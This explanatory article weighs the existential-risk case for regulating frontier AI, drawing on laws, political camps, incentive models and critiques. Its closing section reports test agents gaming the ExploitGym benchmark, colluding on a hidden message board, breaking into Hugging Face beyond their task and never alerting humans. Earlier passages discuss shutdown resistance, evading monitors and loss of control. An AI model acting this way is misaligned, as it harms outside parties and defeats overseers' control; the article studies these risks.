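# Existential-Risk Arguments for Government Regulation of Advanced AI, from Technology Founders to Progressives and Conservatives

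## What is being argued, and by whom

Existential-risk arguments for AI regulation hold that governments should impose binding rules on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because such systems could kill people on a vast scale or permanently escape human control. For decades, mainly a few computer scientists and philosophers worried about this. By December 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies, a democratic socialist senator and some of the best-known broadcasters on the American right had all endorsed some version of the argument, and Congress was preparing to take it up. These people agree on little else, and they use the key words to mean different things.

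### The harms people fear

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overturn would qualify, even if everyone survived. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition, and surveys the candidates. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, from which humanity could still recover.

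Legislators have set the bar for "catastrophic" much lower. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A California Assembly committee analysed an earlier draft that set the threshold at 100 people. A single airliner crash can kill that many. Arguments about extinction therefore often support laws that apply to much smaller disasters, and someone who thinks AI-caused extinction is a fantasy can still vote for them.

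Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering biology questions and drafting letters. A statute needs a definition that officials can measure, so California's SB 53 counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train it. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Computing power is a crude stand-in for danger, and legislators required a state agency to review the definition every year.

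Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans across essentially all intellectual tasks, though the definition of this term also varies. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a ban, uses it for systems that significantly outperform all humans on nearly every cognitive task. An Associated Press report carried by the television station WPXI in December 2026 uses it for models that exceed human-level intelligence, which is a lower threshold. A ban based on the lower threshold would take effect sooner.

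Most of the feared routes to disaster fall into two groups. In the first, a person misuses the system. For example, someone with little training in biology might ask a model how to make and release a dangerous pathogen, and get expert-level help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review by more than 100 experts that makes no policy recommendations. It reports that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a weaker result than finding that the models do give such help.

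In the second, the danger comes from the AI system itself. For example, a model could copy itself onto computers its developer does not control and defeat every attempt to shut it down. Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Bengio and colleagues also require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition but cautions that even an irreversible loss need not end in extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both systems that actively undermine human control and people who passively give it up, for instance by handing over one decision after another until nobody can take them back.

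People disagree deeply about how much of this is likely, and AI systems are developing faster than the evidence about their risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Much of the disagreement over regulation is about which of these mistakes is worse.

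### What "regulation" can mean

People who want AI regulation may want very different measures. The proposals, from weakest to strongest, are disclosure, incident reporting, outside audits, liability, government testing, licensing, a temporary pause and a permanent ban.

Under a disclosure law such as SB 53, a large developer must write a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, post it online and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role outsiders played in them. It may redact trade secrets. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, and no official can block a model's release. The state can penalise the company for making false statements or failing to follow its own plan.

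Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. California gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In AGORA's copy of the law, loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. The public sees only an anonymised annual summary of the reports.

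In an audit, the developer must open its models and records to an independent examiner, who checks whether the developer follows its own safety rules. The draft of SB 53 that the California Assembly committee analysed required such audits but postponed them to 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors. The enacted law does not include the requirement.

Liability requires a developer to pay for harm after its system causes it, and lets the developer decide how much caution to take to avoid having to pay. Courts can make a company pay for a data breach or a death. They can do little about harm that exceeds what the company can pay for, and they could do nothing after human extinction because no courts would remain.

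Government testing obliges a developer to hand its model to a public body for examination, usually before release. If the testers can only report a bad result, the measure is a more trustworthy form of disclosure, but if they can stop the release, it comes close to a licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so both testers and auditors can miss a dangerous ability.

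Under licensing, a developer needs government approval before training or releasing a model, as a drug maker does before selling a drug. Under every weaker measure, a company may go ahead unless somebody has grounds to stop it.

A pause requires developers to stop work on more capable models for a time. The group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign for one in December 2026, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the AP in a report carried by WPXI that halting all frontier development would give a slow Congress time to write good law. A permanent ban forbids developers from ever building a particular kind of system. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one for superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* falls between the two. It calls for a prohibition with no end date, which governments could lift once scientists broadly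 agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it.

The ordering is rough, because a court award large enough to bankrupt a company could deter more than a government test that every company passes. But the ordering reflects the parties' main disagreement, which is over how much of the decision to build should move from the company to the state.

### The parties

The technology founders who ask for rules include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, all of whom warn about the technology they are building. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction", according to an AP report published by WPXI. The founders disagree about which rules they would accept.

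Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Their best-known text is the 2023 manifesto of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argues that more technology can solve any material problem. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare it with texts from two rival camps and say that accelerationists see regulation as a threat to both innovation and a country's standing against its rivals. If Andreessen is right about growth, each year of delay means losing benefits that advocates of caution leave out of their arguments.

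Progressives are divided over extinction risk. The sceptics among them regard extinction warnings as hype or as a distraction from harms that people already suffer. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite the Distributed AI Research Institute as an example and list surveillance, worker exploitation and racial bias among this camp's concerns. These critics want regulation but reject the existential-risk argument for it.

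Some progressives take the extinction warnings seriously and want strict limits on AI. Sanders, the most prominent of them, told the Senate in December 2026 that AI development should count as a national emergency.

Populist conservatives distrust large technology firms and want AI restrained. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that issued it. So did Susan Rice, who held senior posts under three Democratic presidents. Signing a one-sentence statement doesn't commit anyone to a policy programme, but this combination of signatories is rare in American politics.

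The AI safety movement, a network of researchers and nonprofits, developed the extinction argument and supplies much of its vocabulary. Its organisations include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly limit advanced AI by international agreement. The movement overlaps with the industry it criticises, and several technology founders have signed its statements.

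### From the 2023 statement to December 2026

In March 2023 Musk and many others in the field signed an open letter that asked for a pause in AI development. The Center for AI Safety's much shorter *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence calls on the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement carried weight because of who signed it. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The one-sentence statement does not mention law or government,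 so a signatory could have wanted research grants, a licensing agency or a ban, and could later change position without contradicting it. It drew suspicion at once, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

One signatory of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call stressed in Asia Times that it asked for a global ban, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a temporary pause.

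In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The alarm that followed reached the White House. In September, Altman, Amodei and Musk joined the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing a voluntary accord with President Trump, which provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" and resisted anything that might slow the industry.

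On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues give the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was not the main reason. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* points to high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, though he thinks the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, however, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as electricity bills.

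Trump will still have his veto when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that shortly before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto", though he added that deals would probably follow. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Based on the November figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House. Some Republicans have joined bills to slow AI down, and a Republican co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, but nobody has shown that enough Republicans would vote to override a veto.

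Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, and states can pass laws without waiting for Washington. That makes preemption, when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, one of the main things the parties have to bargain over. Democrats have not settled their position on it. In March 2026, the White House published its own legislative framework, in which it asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to an AP report on WPXI. The AP's summary of the framework does not include catastrophic risk.

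## The theoretical case for government regulation

Advocates of binding rules tell different stories about how AI might go wrong, but most of their arguments rest on the same four premises:

1. Advanced AI may cause irreversible harm on a vast scale.
2. Developers will not prevent enough of that harm unaided.
3. Government can reduce the harm at acceptable cost.
4. Waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

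Someone who accepts all four claims has a reason to want rules now. Someone who rejects only the fourth can support the same rules later, and someone who rejects only the second can leave the work to the companies.

The first premise requires only a real chance of disaster, large enough to justify efforts to reduce it. Either of the two routes is enough to support the premise, so a person who doubts that AI systems could escape control can still accept it because of engineered pandemics. Irreversibility matters because people usually make a technology safer by learning from its accidents. As Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, nobody can learn from an accident that ends humanity, so the precautions have to come first.

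The second premise, about incentives, is that ordinary commercial pressure leads developers to take too few precautions and that existing law does not correct this. The premise can hold even if developers are not reckless or dishonest.

The third premise is the most demanding, and advocates often argue for it the least. It holds only if a measure lowers the risk, officials can run it, and its total drawbacks, including lost benefits and lost freedom, are smaller than the harm it averts. Advocates also have to defend it separately for each kind of regulation, since showing that AI is dangerous doesn't show that a licence would make it safer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues optimistically that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world,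 and that complying would cost those companies a small fraction of what they spend on development. He grants that his proposals would be much less useful if computing power stopped driving progress.

For the fourth premise to hold, some important step must be impossible to undo, and clear warning must be liable to arrive after it.

### Why a careful firm spends too little

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, such as the harm from factory smoke. With AI, the cost is the risk of a possible disaster, and the size of that disaster creates a separate problem.

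Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion can spend $50 billion on safety work that would cut by one percentage point the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. The work would save society an expected one percent of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. But the firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so the work would save the firm an expected one percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A firm that considers only its own money will not do the work, and society will miss out on an expected net gain of $950 billion.

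The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If the disaster would cost $500 billion and the victims could collect in full from the firm, the firm's calculation would match society's. Once the damage exceeds $1 trillion, the firm's expected saving stays at $10 billion however much worse the disaster gets, so the firm has too little incentive to prevent the disasters that worry people most.

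A chief executive who expects to die in an AI disaster has more to lose than shares. This narrows the gap between private and public incentives to prevent one but does not close it, since even a frightened executive is unlikely to weigh eight billion other lives as heavily as his own. AI also has positive externalities. A developer whose model helps to cure a disease collects only part of the benefit, so the market may supply too little AI as well as too little safety. Accelerationists stress the shortfall in AI, and advocates of regulation stress the shortfall in safety. The theory establishes that both exist, but not which is larger.

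Firms have a similar reason to neglect preparing for cases where prevention fails. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes such preparation as a public good. Everyone benefits from it, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for emergency capacity that may go unused. Each company would therefore like the others to provide it.

### What the courts can fix

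If firms underspend because they do not pay for the harm they cause, an obvious remedy is to make them pay. Liability law does this for ordinary accidents but works badly when the harm exceeds what the responsible party owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a mathematical model of accidents to analyse "judgment proof" parties, which cannot pay in full what a court says they owe. Such parties take too little care, because their victims bear whatever part of the loss they cannot cover. The $1 trillion firm would be judgment proof in a $100 trillion disaster, since it could cover only about 1% of the loss.

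Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance, accepts this point. He writes in the magazine Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy, since it puts an insurer's money at stake alongside the firm's, although no insurer could pay out $100 trillion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, because they can then charge careless firms more. When insurers cannot observe care, insurance makes incentives worse, because the firm can be careless at the insurer's expense. An insurer of frontier AI would therefore have to judge the quality of a laboratory's safety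 work, which is much the same task that a government tester would face.

Weil's own solution, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. These would make developers pay in advance for disasters after which nobody could collect. Suppose a careless practice creates a one in 100,000 chance of the $100 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a one in 50 chance of a related but much smaller accident. If courts charged the firm an extra $50 billion whenever the smaller accident happened, its expected bill would rise by $1 billion, giving it the right incentive to take care.

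However, a court using this method cannot charge a firm more than the firm is worth. In the earlier example, the risk was a full percentage point, valued at $1 trillion. To charge for that, a court would have to take the entire firm, and even this would be enough only if the small accident were certain to happen.

Weil acknowledges other limits to his approach. In a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, he says it has trouble with dangers that are unlikely to produce small accidents first, and cannot hold a leading laboratory responsible for provoking its rivals into moving faster. In a discussion of his forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that firms might learn to eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the large risk. He adds in the post that current American law requires victims to prove negligence and sharply restricts punitive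 damages, so legislators or judges would have to change the law for his approach to work. Stronger liability would still help with the many disasters that a firm could pay for, but someone has to act before the harm occurs when a disaster would be too large for the firm to cover.

### The race between developers

In a race dynamic, each developer or state becomes less cautious because it fears that its rivals will. A simple game shows how this can happen even when all developers would prefer to be careful. Two developers each choose to be cautious or fast. The table gives the payoffs, with a developer's own payoff first and its rival's second.

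| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **You are cautious** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **You are fast** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If your rival is cautious, you get 10 by being fast and 8 by being cautious. If your rival is fast, you get 4 by being fast and 2 by being cautious. Being fast gives you more whatever your rival does, so game theorists say it "dominates". Your rival reasons the same way, so you both go fast and get 4 each, although you would each have got 8 if you had both been cautious.

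Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 3 on any developer that goes fast.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **You are cautious** | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
| **You are fast** | 7, 2 | 1, 1 |

With the penalty, caution yields 8 and speed yields 7 if the rival is cautious. If the rival is fast, caution yields 2 and speed yields 1. Both developers therefore choose caution, so each gets 8 and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect, because speed was worth exactly 2 more than caution whatever the rival did. Both developers gain from the rule, so a company can sincerely ask for regulation while racing as hard as it can.

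The result depends on the assumed payoffs. If both developers believed that a race would probably kill them, their payoff when both go fast might be 1 instead of 4. Speed would then no longer dominate, because caution would be the better reply to a fast rival even without a penalty. Developers who meet repeatedly may also cooperate without a regulator. But Mengesha cites experiments modeled on climate policy, in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avert a disaster. When players did not know where the danger threshold lay, as AI developers do not, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

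Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who reject most of the existential-risk case, accept this account of races between companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they list American industries that once competed by neglecting safety, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. They say the race ended in each industry once regulation forced companies to bear the costs of their safety practices.

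The remedy is weaker when the regulator has no authority over the rival. Suppose only your government imposes the penalty. Your foreign rival still does better by going fast. You then get 2 by being cautious and 1 by going fast, so you choose caution and the rival gets 10. Without the rule, you would each have got 4. The world now has one reckless developer instead of two, which may be worth something. But the rule has cut your industry's payoff from 4 to 2, which gives your government a strong reason to repeal it, so the race is now between states instead of companies.

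Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, therefore holds that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification, so that each state can check that its rivals are also holding back. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried because they think accidents mostly hurt the country that permits them, which gives each government its own reason to be careful. They also observe that nuclear power never set off a race as nuclear weapons did. Their argument is persuasive for a badly supervised hospital system but much less so for a pathogen or for software that copies itself across borders, and their analysis excludes military AI. The American camps draw opposite conclusions about China from these arguments.

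### Irreversibility and keeping options open

Barnett works at MIRI, but *The Closing Window* is written for readers who are undecided about a halt. It examines whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to.

A government that wants to contain a dangerous model has a far easier task before training than after it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which fill a large building that inspectors can find. The finished model can run on a few chips, and the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on many machines, and nobody has found a way to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone.

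Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. After two years, the same ability would need a ninth of the computing power on the lowest estimate and 1/3,600 on the highest. A rule that covers only very large training runs would soon miss smaller but still dangerous ones.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and uses his own judgement to rate how hard each would be to reverse. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model. He rates six more as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. He thinks governments could undo the remaining four, including the political influence of AI companies.

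His remedy is to keep the option of restraint open. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with better information, "option value". Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will cause 1,000 units of harm, that restraint would prevent the harm at a cost of 100, and that restraint will be possible later only if governments spend 10 on groundwork now. If they do nothing, the expected loss is 50. If they restrain AI at once, they lose 100 for certain. If they do the groundwork and impose restraint only if the danger proves real, the expected cost is 10 plus 5% of 100, or 15. Keeping the option open therefore has the lowest expected cost, even though there is a 95% chance that restraint will never be needed.

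As groundwork, Barnett proposes that governments track AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places. Governments would also fund research into telling training apart from ordinary use, make companies report capabilities and incidents, and begin talks between Washington and Beijing. None of this would stop anyone from building anything. He describes the costs as relatively small, though one suggestion, restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, would push start-ups into renting from the large cloud companies.

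The weakness in this calculation is that an option is valuable only to someone who knows when to use it. If the evidence arrives after the point of no return, the groundwork has cost 10 and the expected loss of 50 remains. Barnett says that nobody knows where the points of no return lie and concludes that governments should act early. But the earlier they impose actual restraint, the closer they come to incurring the full cost of 100 to guard against a danger that may not exist. Option value is therefore a good argument for low-cost preparation but a much weaker one for a ban.

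Rules can also be hard to reverse, because agencies acquire staff and allies and industries reorganise around licensing requirements. Someone who wants to keep options open should also count the options that regulation can close off.

### Is the central risk argument sound?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the first premise by criticizing Joe Carlsmith's version of the best-known argument that AI systems might take control from people. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful systems that pursue goals, and that developers will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that merely look attractive to use. He concludes that some of the faulty systems will seek power over people and that humanity will eventually lose all power,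 which will be an existential catastrophe.

Much of the theoretical case for regulation depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power. Power would help an agent achieve whatever it ultimately wants, whether that is curing cancer or making paperclips.

Thorstad replies that this argument conflates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument depends on the third claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals might limit its pursuit of power for similar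 reasons.

Defenders answer that training often instils the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts their examples, such as a program that learned to put a bucket over its head when researchers rewarded it for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes. But he notes that these examples often involve very simple systems and that modern language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for sensible moral reasons.

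He also examines a mathematical defence by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that under most possible sets of values an agent does better by keeping its options open. In a simplified version, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its values are shuffled at random over the ten outcomes, shutdown is best only one time in ten, so it seems that most agents would resist being switched off.

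Thorstad responds by replacing shutdown with a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, full of harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offers 91 outcomes against the other nine, the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there and stay. Either engineers have an easy fix, or the number of outcomes is a poor guide to how a real agent behaves. Thorstad favours the second conclusion, because training does not assign values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decently raised person likely to harm her.

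These are serious objections, and anyone who claims to have proved that advanced AI will seize power should withdraw the claim. But regulation can still be justified. Thorstad disputes the claim that a wide range of agents would *probably* seek catastrophic power, and the case for regulation needs a much weaker claim. Carlsmith's premise is only that *some* systems will seek such power, and a single sufficiently capable one could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad's criticism also doesn't apply to misuse, because a person who wants to start a pandemic doesn't need the AI to have a harmful goal of its own.

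GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence in any case, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently when carrying out a task. Tests and incident reports show how systems have actually behaved.

Finally, Thorstad argues that a worry with so much influence on policy should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. That standard seems right for a ban or a licence, but too high for a rule that asks companies to report accidents.

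### Restriction or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to the third premise. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people in control of how organisations use it. They favour a good deal of regulation, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on models that anyone can download.

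Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that a model usually lacks the information to distinguish a request for a persuasive advertisement from a request for a fraudulent email, so safeguards inside the model will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters can catch fraud whoever wrote the message, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whether or not a customer had help from AI. Restriction relies on a single barrier, so a society that has built no other defences is unprotected once a model leaks or training becomes cheap.

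They also doubt that a badly flawed system would ever reach a position of power. If a robot sent out for paperclips ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work.

For most harms this is good advice, and Mengesha gives another reason to follow it. Even a safeguard that works 99 times in 100 will probably fail at least once in a hundred uses, so a society that relies on prevention alone needs safeguards that never fail. But resilience works only if enough people and institutions survive to recover, which an existential catastrophe rules out. The argument from gradual trust also has a gap. It depends on a system behaving in tests as it will behave later, and on its being able to do little damage before it is deployed, but the agents that broke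 into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still undergoing tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the two strategies can conflict. Releasing models for anyone to download spreads power and helps defenders, but they accept that it could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and changing course if the evidence changes. Barnett would reply that nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A government cannot follow both strategies when deciding whether to allow such releases, and compromise offers little help.

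### Guesswork about probabilities

Nobody knows how much a safety measure reduces the risk of AI catastrophe, though the example of the trillion-dollar firm assumed that someone does. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but there is no record of AI catastrophes and no reliable model for predicting them. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A column in Big Technology, written after the Hugging Face attack, also objects that attaching a percentage to a guess makes it look like mathematics, but adds that dismissing the fears completely would be unwise.

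A decision can be sound without a precise estimate of the risk, however. In the example, the firm's $50 billion would be well spent from society's point of view if it cut the chance of disaster by more than one in 2,000. A legislator has to judge whether the measure in front of her would reduce the risk by more than that, and she can do so without choosing between 2% and 25%. A government that declines to estimate the risk and leaves AI alone is still acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost.

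This reply can prove too much. If advocates value the disaster at $100 quadrillion, to account for all the future people who would never live, the same spending pays for itself if it cuts the risk by just one in two million. Critics are right to distrust a method that can justify any restriction if the stakes are set high enough.

A deeper problem is that a rule might increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI to a few companies would do this, because it would weaken defenders and make everyone depend on the same few models. If nobody knows whether a measure raises or lowers the danger, multiplying its effect by a huge number only makes the uncertainty larger. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Reporting requirements meet that standard fairly easily, but licences and bans do not, because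 their value depends on which view is correct.

### What governments might do with the power

Officials can misapply even a well-founded rule, because they make mistakes, serve their own interests or come under the influence of the firms they oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), describes what can happen when governments fear a technology. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a Senate bill's first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Federal officials also tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Narayanan and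 Kapoor are also concerned about some recent uses of government power over AI, including the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

They also argue from principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they regard the belief that AI threatens human survival as one of these. Advocates of regulation can answer that the principle protects choices whose consequences fall mainly on the chooser. A laboratory that risks everyone's life is also imposing a controversial belief, that the risk is worth taking, on people who never agreed to it. Both sides can therefore claim to defend consent, and the principle alone does not decide between them.

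Weak government is a problem for every option. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience requires more from the American government than restriction does, since Congress would have to fund it and many agencies would have to cooperate, which they have rarely done well. They grant that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. But they warn that officials who cannot manage ordinary policy work will be tempted to use emergency powers instead.

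Belfield answers fears of overreach by arguing that regulators would deal with only a few giant companies. That holds only while dangerous models remain enormously expensive to train. Barnett and his opponents agree that as training gets cheaper, effective restriction has to reach smaller computers and more people. Barnett sees this as a reason to act before training gets cheaper, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason not to rely on restriction at all.

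Critics ask supporters of restriction to say in advance how far the restrictions would go. Barnett's plan shows why the question is fair. He expects that restraint lasting more than a few months would require limits on research itself, and he suggests that governments might keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He does not specify the exact scope of those limits.

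## Tests and incidents: how AI systems have behaved

For years, people who argued that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes relied mostly on theory and small laboratory examples. In July 2026 they got a real case, when AI agents (models that work through long tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was testing attacked another company without being told to. Anthropic disclosed similar breaches later that month, and British government testers began to measure how often models behave this way.

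### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and the company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. To pass each task, an agent had to exploit one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

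Many of the 898 tasks were unintentionally impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared internal system. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198.

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents handed out assignments and vetoed one another's plans. Some gave up their own chance of passing so they could run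 an experiment for the others.

About 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

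METR inferred the agents' motive from the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, which may not capture everything that drove them. In METR's account, the agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, and they hoped Hugging Face's files would show how it worked. OpenAI says instead that they were looking for the answers. The evidence fits both accounts. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of them. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, and the agents had already worked out the correct flags, so they could have passed by submitting them without attacking Hugging Face.

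The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most carried on. One refused to take part, and another held back from deleting Hugging Face's machines. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The company paused some tests, made repairs and resumed on 7 July, but by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

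Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert went off, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

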